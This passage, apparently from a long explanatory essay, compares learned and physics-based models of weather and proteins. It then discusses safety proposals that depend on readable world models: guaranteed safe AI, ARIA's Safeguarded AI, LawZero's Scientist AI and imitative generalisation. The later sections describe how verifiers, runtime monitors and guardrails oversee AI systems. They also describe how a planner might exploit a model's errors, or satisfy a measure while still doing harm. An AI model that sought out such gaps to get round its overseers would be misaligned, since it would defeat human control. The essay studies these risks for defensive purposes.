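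Baek and colleagues acknowledge that NEO's symbols are not guaranteed to match human concepts. The four directions are an easy case, and people had also used them to generate the data. On BabyTheorist, where the changes are more varied, NEO got no further than the second of eight single-object levels and failed the first multi-object level.

### Predicates without names

Logic learners can also invent terms. Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning and Refinement of Causal Models through Dynamic Predicate Invention*, describe an agent that writes its world model as logical rules. When it cannot explain a change with the predicates it has, it builds a new one from a template. One template is

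P(X, Y) ← Q(X, Z), R(Z, Y)

If Q and R both mean "is a parent of", P means "is a grandparent of". The learner would call P something like `p1`, and a reader would have to recognise that it means "is a grandparent of". With other choices of Q and R, P could be a relation that no language has a word for.

The agent had to cross a small grid with lava on it. It succeeded in its second episode, while PPO, the conventional learner, first succeeded in its 129th. The final model had 43 rules, 28 of which defined invented predicates. Crespo-Fernández and colleagues illustrate five of these predicates and interpret one, `p2`, as "moving". The agent used `p2` in its rules for both walking and dying in lava, much as a person might. But the researchers chose which predicates to show and interpreted them without testing whether other readers would agree. Users also supply the templates, the basic predicates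 and their types, so the agent built its new concepts from human ones.

One clear counterexample would refute the claim that the shortest program always uses human terms, and NEO's compound symbols come close to being one. Small cases are much weaker evidence about Wentworth's hypothesis. In a double pendulum, all four variables affect the motion, so a summary has few, if any, irrelevant details to leave out. A fairer test would use an environment with many irrelevant details, and learners that start without human language, code or handpicked predicates.

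## Weather and protein structure, where learned models overtook physical simulation

The learners in the last section had to find their own terms with little knowledge of the world. Physicists and chemists have had centuries to find theirs, and have used them to write detailed, legible models of the atmosphere and of molecules. Neural networks now outperform some of these models. The gap in performance measures how much competitiveness we lose by requiring a legible model in domains much messier than a grid game.

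### Equations on a grid

A numerical weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores the average temperature, wind, humidity and pressure in each. It uses the equations of physics to calculate how these values will change over the next few minutes, then repeats this from the new values. Suppose a wind of 10 metres per second blows into a box from a neighbouring box that is 1 degree warmer, and their centres are 10 km apart. The wind warms the box by 10 × 1/10,000 = 0.001 degrees per second, or 0.6 degrees in ten minutes.

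Many clouds are smaller than a weather model's grid boxes, so the equations can't represent them directly. Modellers use formulas called parameterisations, which estimate the combined effect of small processes from each box's averages. A simple one lets cloud form once the average humidity passes, say, 80 per cent, because some of the air in the box is probably saturated by then. Experts tune numbers like this threshold by hand.

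Researchers usually compare new methods with the physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Its HRES version makes a single detailed forecast. Its ensemble, ENS, makes 50 forecasts from slightly different starting points to show the range of possible weather.

Lipton would call such a model largely decomposable, because a meteorologist can explain what each variable and most of the formulas stand for. But nobody can simulate it by hand. Lewis Fry Richardson tried during the First World War, with a far coarser grid. He took about six weeks to calculate the change in pressure over six hours, and his answer was wildly wrong.

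### Learning the next six hours

Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, replaced the equations with a graph network, the type of network from which Cranmer and colleagues extracted force laws. GraphCast has 36.7 million weights and makes a forecast as follows:

1. It takes the current weather and the weather six hours earlier, on a grid of about a million points with 227 numbers at each.
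2. An encoder transfers this information to a mesh of 40,962 points spread evenly over the globe.
3. The mesh points exchange messages in 16 rounds. Some links are short and others cross a large part of the globe, so distant regions can affect each other within a few rounds.
4. A decoder converts the result into a change in every number on the original grid, which gives the weather six hours later.

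GraphCast makes a ten-day forecast in 40 steps of six hours, each starting from the last prediction. Lam and colleagues trained the network on 39 years of past weather, which took about four weeks on 32 of Google's specialised chips. It had a lower error than HRES on 90.3 per cent of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and forecast length, and most of the exceptions were in the stratosphere. A ten-day forecast takes GraphCast under a minute on one chip. HRES takes about an hour on a supercomputer, but its forecast has a finer resolution.

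Part of GraphCast's advantage comes from blurring. Suppose a storm is equally likely to bring a town winds of 10 or 30 metres per second. A forecast of 20 has a squared error of 100 in either case, while a forecast of 30 has a squared error of 0 or 400, which averages 200. Training on squared error therefore favours a forecast of 20, although that wind speed will not occur. To check how much this mattered, Lam and colleagues blurred both models' forecasts to minimise each model's error, and GraphCast still did better on 88 per cent of the targets.

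Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, avoided the blur by generating many possible futures. GenCast is a diffusion model that starts from random noise and repeatedly refines it into one possible state of the weather 12 hours ahead, given the two latest states. Different noise produces a different future. GenCast did better than ENS on 97.4 per cent of 1,320 targets, measured by a score that takes into account the whole range of predictions. One 15-day forecast takes about eight minutes on a single chip, and many can run in parallel.

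If being caught unprepared for a tropical cyclone costs 100 times as much as preparing, GenCast's forecasts five days ahead were estimated to be worth about twice as much as those from ENS.

### Learned forecasts in daily use

ECMWF put its own learned model, AIFS, into operation at the end of February 2025. An ensemble version with 51 members followed on 1 July and, according to ECMWF (2025), outperformed physical models by up to 20 per cent on measures such as surface temperature. AIFS also has some simple physics built in. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes layers that keep certain outputs within physical bounds, which substantially improved rainfall forecasts. A second version of both models went live on 12 May 2026. ECMWF (2026) compares the gain in skill from AIFS to ten years of research and development on physical models.

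The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) launched three forecasting systems on 17 December 2025, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). One of them, AIGFS, makes single forecasts. Wang, Cui and colleagues made it by fine-tuning a Google DeepMind model, and in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (2025) they call it an emulator of GFS, NOAA's physical model. AIGFS uses 0.3 per cent of the computing that GFS needs, according to TechSpot, though this figure excludes training. The learned ensemble, AIGEFS, needs 9 per cent of the computing of the physical ensemble for comparable skill, according to WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*.

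The third system, HGEFS, combines the learned ensemble with the physical one. In early tests it consistently outperformed both, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), so the physical forecasts must have contributed something the learned ones lacked. Both agencies still run their physical models. ECMWF's learned ensemble launched with a resolution of 31 km, compared with 9 km for its physical one. ECMWF described the physical ensemble as indispensable for fine detail and for the links between the atmosphere and the rest of the Earth system.

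### What learned models take from physical ones

GraphCast and GenCast learned from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. Nobody has measured temperature and wind at every point on the globe for 40 years, so ECMWF filled the gaps by running a physical model and repeatedly correcting it with observations from satellites, balloons and weather stations. Over parts of the ocean with few instruments, much of the data comes from the model's equations. But because of the corrections, a network trained on ERA5 can learn to avoid errors that the physical model makes when it runs without them, which helps explain how learned models could overtake physical simulation.

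Most learned models also need a physical model to estimate the current weather, from which each forecast starts. This estimate comes from the same process of correction, called data assimilation. When ECMWF upgraded its physical system in May 2026, the estimate became more accurate, but AIFS forecasts that started from it became significantly worse. They recovered only after ECMWF retrained the network on the new estimates. AIFS had presumably adapted to quirks of the old estimates, and no one could have found this adaptation by reading its weights.

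ECMWF is working on networks that forecast directly from observations, and one prototype already runs in real time. If these networks succeed, they will remove both forms of dependence. In its 2026 presentation, ECMWF described such systems as not yet proven in operation.

### Weather that breaks records

A learned model is trained only on past weather, so it may predict unprecedented heat less accurately than a physical model, whose equations still hold. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They collected the cases in 2020 where the weather at a point on land broke the local record for that month, including 162,751 cases of record heat. The physical model HRES predicted record heat, cold and wind more accurately than GraphCast and two other learned models at almost every forecast length. The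 learned models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts were capped.

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, a team that includes the earlier study's lead author, found that the ranking depends on how one counts mistakes. The table converts their rates for 2022 into numbers per 1,000 heat records that occurred:

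| Model | Records predicted | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physical) | 531 | 469 | 990 |
| GraphCast | 301 | 699 | 298 |
| Aurora | 268 | 732 | 112 |
| Pangu-Weather | 184 | 816 | 182 |

HRES correctly predicted the most records but also raised by far the most false alarms. A score based only on records that happened favours HRES because it excludes the false alarms in the last column. Another score, which can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss, favours the learned models on longer forecasts. Zhang and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection by also reporting measures that count false alarms, and HRES did better than the learned models on those too. Biegert and colleagues found that all the models' forecasts were roughly equally informative about extremes, though Pangu-Weather's were the least informative.

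The learned models in both studies give a single forecast. They were trained to minimise squared or absolute error, which rewards predicting the mean or median of the possible outcomes. That alone would make them underestimate records. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares learned ensembles with ECMWF's physical ensemble. The learned ensembles came from WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast, and WeatherNext 2, a newer Google model that *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) compares with GenCast. Three days ahead, the two models' errors in the probability of record heat were 21 and 24 per cent lower than the physical ensemble's. Between 39 and 45 per cent of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physical ensemble, compared with at most 21 per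 cent for either learned ensemble.

This result depends on the choice of reference data. Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against ECMWF's operational weather estimates, which contain 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5 contains 622,799, and only 317,268 appear in both. When they used ERA5 instead, most of the learned models' advantage disappeared, and the physical ensemble predicted records better for some forecast times. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations again favoured the learned models, but by a smaller margin.

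The study covers one variable in one year, so its result may not hold for cyclones or extreme rain. But the claim that learned models fail on unprecedented weather now looks too broad. An engineer who wants to keep a physical model for its performance on extremes would have to show that it predicts the particular kind of event better than a learned model does.

### A hybrid with readable parts

In *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023), Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues kept the equations for large-scale air flow and replaced the parameterisations with a neural network. Their model, NeuralGCM, uses a conventional solver at each step to calculate how the air moves. The network takes the column of air above each point as input and outputs corrections to the temperature, humidity and wind at each height. They trained the solver and network together, adjusting the weights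 to improve the whole system's forecasts.

A meteorologist can still read the flow equations and print what the network adds, such as 2 degrees of warming per day at a height of 5 km. The cause of that warming is harder to find, because a single network covers condensation, sunlight and turbulence, which an ordinary model calculates with separate formulas. The network may also be compensating for errors in the solver.

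Price and colleagues describe NeuralGCM's forecasts as competitive with operational ensembles, but note that its grid was about ten times coarser and that it would be hard to scale up. These limitations may reflect how much engineering each approach has received rather than a permanent drawback of keeping the equations.

### Folding a protein by calculation

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen argued that this is usually the shape with the lowest free energy, which would make it possible in principle to predict the shape from physics alone.

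A molecular dynamics simulation of protein folding uses a force field, a set of formulas for the forces between atoms. The formulas treat chemical bonds roughly as springs, make opposite charges attract, and push atoms apart when they come too close. The program calculates all the forces, moves each atom slightly and repeats the process. A step typically covers two femtoseconds, so simulating a millisecond takes 500 billion steps. In 2011, researchers at D. E. Shaw Research used a supercomputer built for such simulations to simulate the folding of 12 small proteins, none with more than about 80 amino acids. Many proteins have several hundred and take longer to fold.

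DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 uses evidence from evolution instead of simulating how a protein folds. Suppose a positively charged amino acid at position 12 attracts a negatively charged one at position 85. If a mutation makes position 12 negative, a second mutation that makes position 85 positive can restore the attraction. When related proteins in many species show such paired changes, the two positions are probably close together in the folded protein. AlphaFold 2 collects related sequences, uses them to build a table of relations between every pair of positions, and then places each amino acid in space. It learned to do this from structures that biologists had measured in the laboratory.

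In 2020, DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP14, a contest to predict protein structures that had been measured but not yet published. John Jumper and colleagues later reported a median error of 0.96 ångströms for protein backbones, less than the width of an atom. The next best entry had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

The runner-up also relied on evolutionary data and neural networks, combined with an energy function, so this margin doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by using a legible model. Simulation from physics alone was not a serious competitor for proteins of this size. Its gap to the winner was therefore larger than this margin, but CASP14 did not measure it.

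AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape and a confidence level for each part of it. Unlike a simulation, it can't show how the chain folds, how long folding takes, or which forces hold the shape together. Its accuracy falls when few related sequences are known. It can also predict nearly the same structure for a normal protein and a mutant that misfolds, because their sequences are almost identical.

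### Binding sites that should not bind

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, such as drugs. In 2025, Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested whether AlphaFold 3 and three similar networks had learned the physics of binding. One test used an enzyme whose pocket holds ATP, the molecule cells use as fuel. They replaced the amino acids lining the pocket with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed most of the attractions that hold ATP in place. In another version, they used phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to block the pocket.

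The networks mostly still put ATP in the same place, sometimes with atoms overlapping. They had probably learned where ATP usually goes, because many proteins in the training data hold it in a similar pocket. The altered proteins are unlike anything in nature, so the test does not show that the networks are unreliable for ordinary ones. But protein designers deliberately search among unusual sequences. As with an agent that plans using a flawed world model, the search may settle on a design because the network mispredicts its structure.

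Scientists still use simulation to study how proteins move and change shape, and how tightly drugs bind to them. They also use force fields to check predicted structures. DeepMind used one to remove impossible overlaps between atoms in AlphaFold 2's predictions, which hardly changed their measured accuracy.

Learned models are also moving into drug binding and protein motion. According to its developers, Boltz-2, released in 2025, approached the accuracy of detailed simulations of drug binding and was at least 1,000 times faster. Microsoft's BioEmu, which generates the range of shapes a protein can take, trained partly on more than 200 milliseconds of simulated motion. Simulation is thus becoming a source of training data for protein models, as it already was for weather models, whereas AlphaFold 2 trained mostly on laboratory data.

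### What the readable model costs

Wessel and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much accuracy an overseer would lose by insisting on a physical weather model. For surface temperature three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's error was 25 per cent lower than that of the physical ensemble's raw forecasts, but weather services rarely publish raw forecasts. A standard correction adjusts each location's forecast with a short, readable formula fitted to past errors. It lowered the physical ensemble's error by 14 per cent, leaving it about 15 per cent higher than WeatherNext 2's and only about 4 per cent higher than WeatherGen's. The correction did less to improve forecasts of record heat.

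According to NOAA, the physical model needs over 300 times as much computing as the learned one for a single forecast, and about 11 times as much for an ensemble. A weather service can accept this because it has to run a forecast only a few times a day, but an agent that compares thousands of plans could not wait an hour for each.

Both fields suited neural networks unusually well because they had decades of carefully organised data and researchers agreed on how to score a prediction. General world models that learn from video have similar advantages, since recordings are plentiful and a computer can compare each predicted frame with the real one. We should therefore expect opaque models to predict the next frame better than readable ones, even if experts spend decades working on the readable ones.

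However, accurate prediction is a better measure of success in weather and protein structure than it would be in the vault. People want to know tomorrow's temperature, and a thermometer can confirm whether the forecast was right. A correct prediction of the vault's video doesn't settle whether the diamond is safe. The vault's owners also have nothing comparable to ECMWF's physical model, which supplies training data and can serve as an independent check. A household robot's developers have much the same problem, because they could use a physics engine to predict how a cup will fall but not what the people in the house will do next.

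Weather forecasting also shows that a model can have a readable state even when its transition function is opaque. GraphCast passes only temperatures, winds and other quantities that meteorologists chose from one step to the next. Meteorologists can check the forecast for impossible values at every step, although they can't follow the calculation in between. GraphCast still forecast more accurately than HRES, so a model restricted to a readable state can be accurate.

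Developers could try the same design elsewhere by letting a network carry information forward only in named variables. It works for weather because physicists already knew which quantities are nearly enough to determine what happens next. Nobody has a list of such quantities for a building with a thief in it. If the list left out something that matters, the network would predict badly, or it might learn to encode the missing information in small changes to the named variables.

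## Safety proposals that rest on a readable world model

If the vault's owners had a world model they trusted, they would not have to understand the AI system that runs the building. The system could propose plans, and the owners could carry out only those that keep the diamond safe according to the model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of proposals that work this way. The paper has 17 authors, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Joshua Tenenbaum, who helped create the handwriting model BPL and the intuitive physics engine.

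### A model, a specification and a verifier

In guaranteed safe AI, the developer supplies three components besides the AI system, and regulators and other outsiders can inspect them. The world model predicts how the system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a guarantee, which can be a proof that the system always meets the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

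Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a readable world model but let the AI system remain a black box. They do this because the world model may be much simpler than the system, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well.

Suppose the corridor program is the world model, and the specification is that the agent never stands in cell 4 or 5 without having picked up the key. From the starting state, the program can reach only 14 of its 24 states, and all 14 meet the specification. A verifier can establish this by trying all four actions in each of the 14 states, for a total of 56 transitions. Because this check covers every sequence of actions of any length, the proof holds for any agent, even a neural network that nobody understands.

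The proof applies only to the program, which may not match the real corridor. If the real door gives way when someone pushes it hard, an agent can get into cell 4 without the key even though the proof is correct.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked as intended:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the system's design. |
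| 1 | A black-box simulator learned from data |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to models made by people, such as those in the scientific literature |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world. |

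Genie and GraphCast would be at Level 1. Probabilistic programs written by a language model, as in Wong and colleagues' work, could be at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. Reading the model becomes essential at Level 3, and a full audit of a model like the 4,000-line one of *Montezuma's Revenge* would take a lot of work.

One system can combine several levels, with a stricter model for its sensors than for the people around it. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is poisonous, for example, also depends on what human cells contain, which people have to learn by observation.

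### What a proof is worth if the model may be wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. Suppose a proof covers *n* steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The real system then meets the specification with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the model's chance of being wrong at each step, ε, is 0.001, its chance of making no errors is 99 per cent over ten steps but only 37 per cent over 1,000. A system that acts once a second takes 86,400 steps in a day. To guarantee 99.9 per cent safety for that day, the model could be wrong at most once in about 86 million steps. To be 95 per cent confident of that error rate from testing alone, we would need about 260 million random test steps without an error.

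The true probability may be much higher than the bound, since many errors in a model are harmless. But the bound fails if ε is too low for the situations the system brings about. Developers who measure ε on ordinary behaviour could badly underestimate it for a planner, because a search for promising plans tends to find the model's mistakes.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the system while it runs. If observations contradict the model, a simpler backup controller takes over and brings the system to a safe state. Developers can also approve the system for a limited time and verify it again before they extend its use. These measures help only with errors that people or software can detect. They would not catch a thief who swaps the diamond for a perfect copy, because every observation would still agree with the model.

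### Safeguarded AI changes direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme based on these ideas, which it describes in *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan included a language and platform for storing formal world models and specifications and for checking proofs. Other teams were to train AI systems to use these tools and apply them to real problems. Nine research teams began work on applications in 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

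The programme was also meant to build consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. t3n's *„Nicht in den Abgrund hineinfahren“* reported that Bengio was joining as scientific director and described such gatekeepers as purely hypothetical at the time.

ARIA dropped the machine learning part of the programme in late 2025. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon gain the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its priority. Nora Ammann became director, and Dalrymple stayed on as an adviser.

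In her May 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reports that £18 million moved from machine learning to the tools. She also thinks a timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to advanced AI. ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million.

The toolkit was still under construction in late 2026, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. One of the earlier application teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of mathematical models of those chains. The team is now testing possible uses with companies.

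The change of direction makes the world model much easier to write. A programming language already defines what each instruction does, so a model for software mostly needs assumptions about the hardware, the inputs and what an attacker can do. Ammann still hopes to move on to power grids, transport and medical devices. For scientific models of the climate or epidemics, she suggests that the goal may have to change from proving a model correct to proving it consistent.

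The toolkit will store models as structured objects for AI agents instead of as text files for people. People will work through a separate interface that highlights specifications, assumptions and important decisions. Ammann argues that as machines take over the proofs, people most need to understand and check these parts. Siu and colleagues' capture-the-flag experiment is discouraging, because participants usually failed to reject formulas that allowed their team to lose.

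### A scientist without goals

Bengio is also developing a predictor called Scientist AI at LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in Montreal in June 2025. LawZero started with $30 million, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, or $40 million, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Scientist AI would estimate how likely a claim is to be true or an event is to happen, without pursuing goals of its own. It could serve as a guardrail that blocks an AI agent's actions if they seem too risky.

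LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes two main features of Scientist AI. First, the system learns to separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true". Suppose a company writes in a brochure that its vault is secure. A system trained to imitate text learns to write similar sentences. Scientist AI would instead look for possible explanations of the sentence, such as that the vault is secure or that the company wants customers.

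Second, training never rewards the system for the effects of its answers, a property LawZero calls consequence invariance. A public prediction that a bank will fail can make it fail by causing customers to withdraw their money. If training rewarded the system whenever such a prediction came true, the system could learn to make self-fulfilling predictions.

In July 2026, LawZero announced a paper with a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, this kind of training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. Serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many answers, and nothing in the training encourages that. The argument doesn't guarantee that any particular prediction is correct.

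Scientist AI's explanations do not have to be human-readable code. In an earlier version of Bengio's approach, which Dalrymple and colleagues place on Level 2, a neural network learns to sample theories in proportion to their probability given the data. Developers could encourage readable theories, for example by favouring those that can be translated into ordinary language and back with little loss, but the network that evaluates the theories would still be opaque.

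The distinction between claims and facts resembles that between the human simulator and the direct translator, and it may raise the same training problem. To learn the difference, the system presumably needs examples of established facts, which people can supply confidently only in cases they understand.

### A world model as a vast codebase

Thane Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* (2025) proposes building a world model that is entirely symbolic and separate from any agent. Researchers would search it for knowledge that could make advanced AI safer, such as a method for interpreting neural networks completely. Ruthenis compares reading it to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook. This would be hard, but people already know how to do both.

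Ruthenis would find the model by searching for the shortest description of a large and varied dataset in a language people can read, such as Python. A good compressor writes shared information once and refers back to it, as DreamCoder does with recurring code. Ruthenis therefore expects the shortest description to have a hierarchy of concepts, much like the one people use when they think of a body as organs, tissues and cells.

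The shortest description might still use concepts that nobody recognises. Ruthenis replies that the program would have to define them in Python and that long definitions would count against it. Defining a concept with a neural network would take a lot of code because the program would have to list every weight. The shortest definitions should build on each other in small steps, so a reader could trace an unfamiliar term back to familiar ones and then work forwards again.

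A world model built from simple definitions can still take a lot of reading. If each definition uses three new terms, a reader who follows them down eight levels meets 9,840 terms. Definitions that share terms would reduce this number, but the model's overall structure still matters as much as the simplicity of each definition. A compressed world model might also lack the concepts its readers want to ask about, just as the short program for the Game of Life predicts every cell without defining a glider. Ruthenis's argument relies on Wentworth's natural abstractions to rule this out.

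Ruthenis argues that earlier symbolic systems failed because symbolic programs are hard to search through. The search could instead use neural networks or any other method, as long as its output is symbolic. Ruthenis also argues that requiring a readable language adds only a fixed amount of computation. But the invariance theorem behind this argument limits only the program's added length. It doesn't limit the time needed to find the program, and each extra bit doubles the number of candidates in a brute-force search.

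Ruthenis thinks the work might take three to five years and divides it into three problems:

- Learning high-level concepts from low-level data, such as the concept of a cell from measurements of its molecules. Ruthenis considers the theory for this well developed.
- Recognising a familiar concept in new data. A glider, for instance, moves across the grid, so no fixed group of cells always represents it. Ruthenis has ideas for this but no formal theory.
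- Dividing raw data into samples that are similar enough to learn from. Work on this has barely begun.

The last two problems are similar to those a perception front-end must solve, so the agenda is least developed where written world models are already weakest. Ruthenis also acknowledges that a process powerful enough to find such a model could itself be dangerous.

### People adopt the machine's model

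Christiano and colleagues considered a strategy called imitative generalisation, in which people improve their own model of the world instead of reading a separate one. It has three steps:

1. Define a space of possible changes to the human model. One change might be equivalent to a set of notes about transistors.
2. Train a system to predict what a person, with help from AI assistants, would forecast after accepting a given change.
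3. Search for the change that makes these forecasts most accurate.

People would then have the improved model themselves. If they learned from it how a transistor fault could corrupt the camera's memory, they could recognise an attack that nobody had understood before. They could then label videos of such attacks and train the reporter on those labels.

The second step may be harder than prediction alone. A network can learn directly which video will follow from a plan, but here it also has to learn what a person would conclude from that plan after studying, say, 500 pages of notes. If this takes much more computation, developers will have a strong reason to train only the direct predictor. They could save effort by training the system to answer one fixed question, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, but then people couldn't use it to answer other questions.

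Christiano and colleagues had a similar worry about using AI assistants to do science. They suggest that training a future AlphaFold to predict protein structures could take far fewer resources than training a model to explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Their main objection to imitative generalisation is ontology mismatch, meaning that the most accurate model may contain nothing that corresponds to a human concept such as "diamond".

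### People, institutions and unknown errors

Guaranteed safe AI needs a model of people whenever people affect the outcome. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that such a model can be both readable and highly accurate. They suggest listing a set of possible behaviours without predicting which will occur. The verifier must then show that the system is safe for every behaviour in the set.

A car travelling at 10 metres per second that can slow down by 5 metres per second every second needs two seconds and 10 metres to stop. If pedestrians in the model can move at up to 2 metres per second, the car has to allow for anyone within 4 metres of its path. If they can run at 8 metres per second, that distance grows to 16 metres, and the car will have to drive very slowly along any busy street. Including more pedestrian behaviours in the model makes the proof more reliable, but it also makes the car less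 useful.

This approach works for the car because slowing down is safe whatever the pedestrian does. A chatbot that gives medical or financial advice may have no such safe action, since someone could misuse almost any answer. Institutions are harder still because their behaviour depends on many people who react to one another. Harm is also difficult to define. Developers can use a simpler measure instead, but a planner that optimises against it may find actions that satisfy the measure and still do harm.

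Dalrymple and colleagues also give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. First, a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by an appropriate amount. Second, an AI system that could carry out a complicated and dangerous plan would need accurate predictions, so if such systems are possible, accurate models must be too. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a written model at least makes them explicit.

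The third reply is the most convincing, because people can dispute an assumption only if they know about it. The second shows that an accurate model can exist, as the predictor in the vault does, but not that people could read it. The first reply works better for known uncertainties, such as the strength of a door, than for attacks nobody has thought of, whose probability is much harder for developers to estimate.

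### Who would accept the cost

Developers may prefer a stronger system without these restrictions. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the AI system can stay opaque, so developers can keep their best planner. They also expect verification to take less work over time, because developers can reuse specifications and methods for later systems.

However, the planner can use only plans that the verifier can approve. If the readable model is less accurate than the planner's own (physical weather models, for example, are less accurate than learned ones), the verifier may reject good plans or approve bad ones. These drawbacks are in addition to the computation needed to run the verifier.

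Bengio faces a similar problem. He told The Guardian, in remarks relayed by TRT World, that a guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. LawZero hopes to demonstrate its method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. But Bengio acknowledges in Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) that most leading companies still favour autonomous agents because these could bring immediate profits and lower costs.

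### Narrower uses

A readable model is more practical when an AI system has a limited job in a controlled setting. Ammann describes using a main controller, a monitor and a backup for a power grid or factory. The main controller could be an opaque network, because the proof covers how the three parts behave together. A self-driving car could use the same three parts. Its monitor would check whether the weather and traffic match the model's assumptions, and its backup would follow a shorter list of safety rules.

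A narrow task can still require a complex model. A machine that makes DNA to order only has to accept or reject each sequence, but to prove that it never produces anything dangerous, developers would need a model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

Software has the best working examples. In HACMS, a US military research programme, verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. More recently, Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove security properties of parts of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. When the researchers tried the method on older versions with known faults, it found the faults and could not complete the proof. The project took four weeks, but people reviewed the work at key stages, and earlier verification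 by Signal's foundation sped it up. Google has not published the cost.

ARIA offers each team £2.5 million to £3.5 million to build verified software components, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. These figures give a rough idea of what such work might cost, but they don't show how much performance is lost by using the components.

The clearest measurement of lost performance is still the 6.7 points that Twin lost on the ARC-AGI-3 games. But Twin checked its programs for accuracy, not safety, and they were wrong about 30 per cent of untried cases, so they would be a poor basis for a guarantee. If ε were 0.3, the bound for a ten-step plan would be less than 3 per cent.
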